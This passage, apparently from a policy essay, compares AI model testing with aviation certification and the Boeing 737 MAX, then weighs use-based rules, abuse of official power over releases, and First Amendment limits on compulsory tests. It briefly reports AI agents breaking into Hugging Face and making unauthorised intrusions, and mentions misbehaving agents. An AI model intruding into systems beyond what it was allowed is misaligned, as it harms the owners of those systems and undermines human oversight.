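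Aviation uses both methods. In an airline's safety management system, staff report hazards, managers estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and the company adds precautions. It then uses flight data and further reports to check whether the precautions work. A 2015 rule gave American airlines three years to set up such systems, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the requirement to large manufacturers in 2024. Airlines still can't fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it.

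The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification can be slow and still miss a dangerous flaw. The process took five years, from Boeing's application in 2012 to approval in March 2017. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, although Sanger (2026) writes that Boeing, unlike AI developers, cannot certify its own planes as flight-ready. New flight-control software could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

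A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, for 20 months in the United States.

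Certification had failed partly because officials did not know about a late change, which is a good reason to require new tests when a developer substantially modifies a model, as the American AI Security Act would. But continuous oversight also failed. After the first crash, the FAA had a numerical forecast of more deaths and still chose not to ground the planes. An AI safety management system would need limits that trigger action, such as suspending an agent's internet access after a certain number of unauthorised intrusions. The FAA could also ground every MAX once it decided to, whereas no regulator could shut down every copy of an open-weight model.

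Some people would go further than Stoica and regulate only the uses of AI, not the models. The main argument for this, given by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that developers could experiment without needing licences or having to meet many technical standards. Many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also note that rules on uses can be more onerous than rules on models, because every business that adopts AI has to comply. Testing a model once puts most of the work on its developer and could leave thousands of customers with less to do.

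Rules on how AI is used work best when there is a user to hold responsible, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software. They do little to stop criminals, or agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Such rules therefore make sense for most products in the lower tier, where a general test of the model would reveal little, but they are a weak substitute for testing the few models that could cause a disaster in a criminal's hands or by acting on their own.

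### Officials with power over releases

Someone who trusts neither AI companies nor the government has reason to fear an agency that can block a model. The agency could punish a company for political reasons, favour a competitor, or cite national security to hide its own mistakes. The administration's informal controls already make some of these abuses easier. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but still hasn't published it. A customer that lost access to a model because of a failed test could therefore hardly argue that officials had broken the rules.

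The White House has also gained influence over who may use some models. Anthropic used to choose which partners could use its Mythos cybersecurity model, and OpenAI ran a similar programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that both companies' partner lists now need government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. None of this shows that officials have rewarded political allies, but choosing customers is more open to favouritism than judging a model's safety, because officials can grant or refuse access one company at a time.

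Political pressure can also favour release, a risk overlooked by critics who worry only about officials blocking too much. Trump sees the AI industry as driving the stock market and has resisted anything that could hinder it, according to the Associated Press. Sanger reports that in September he was still calling revelations about misbehaving agents a "HOAX". A testing agency that answered to such a president might clear a dangerous model because holding it back would embarrass him or lower share prices.

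Supporters of testing reply by proposing legal limits, such as the court order that Anthropic's draft bill would require. A judge can restrain a vindictive official but can't make a reluctant one bring a case. To address reluctance, a law could require the agency to publish each decision with its reasons, including any decision to clear a model, and could let the testers report directly to Congress. Judges and selected members of Congress can read classified evidence in private, so people outside the agency can check its work even when details of hacking tests are secret.

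The bills now before Congress would give the government very different amounts of power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and its provisions on the pace of progress would give officials influence over research as well as sales. Someone who could accept a 30-day safety review might reasonably reject that much control.

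A compulsory test would also face a challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing. In 2023 the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that the amendment protects much of what AI models write, partly because users have a right to receive information. On that view, an agency that blocks a chatbot's release is restricting speech in advance.

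Opponents of a release test can also cite a 1990s dispute over encryption, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The decision is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the case could be reheard. Model weights are also less like speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers to learn how something works, as programmers do with code.

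In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech, but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A test of whether a model can break into computers can be justified in a similar way. No court has yet ruled on a compulsory federal safety test for AI models, because no such test exists.

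A testing rule's procedure could matter as much as its purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors either to approve a film within a short, fixed time or to go to court, where they would carry the burden of proof. A 30-day wait, after which officials must clear a model or persuade a judge to block it, would come close to meeting these conditions. A rule against publishing open weights without explicit approval would be much harder to reconcile with them.

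The constitutional risk also depends on what the government tests for. A judge can separate a model's ability to help make a virus from the opinions it expresses. Persuasion is much harder to separate from opinions, because an agency measuring harmful manipulation has to decide which arguments are harmful. Google DeepMind can include manipulation in its own safety policy without raising a constitutional question, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A federal agency that blocked a model for being too persuasive would have a much weaker case than one that blocked it for helping to build a weapon.
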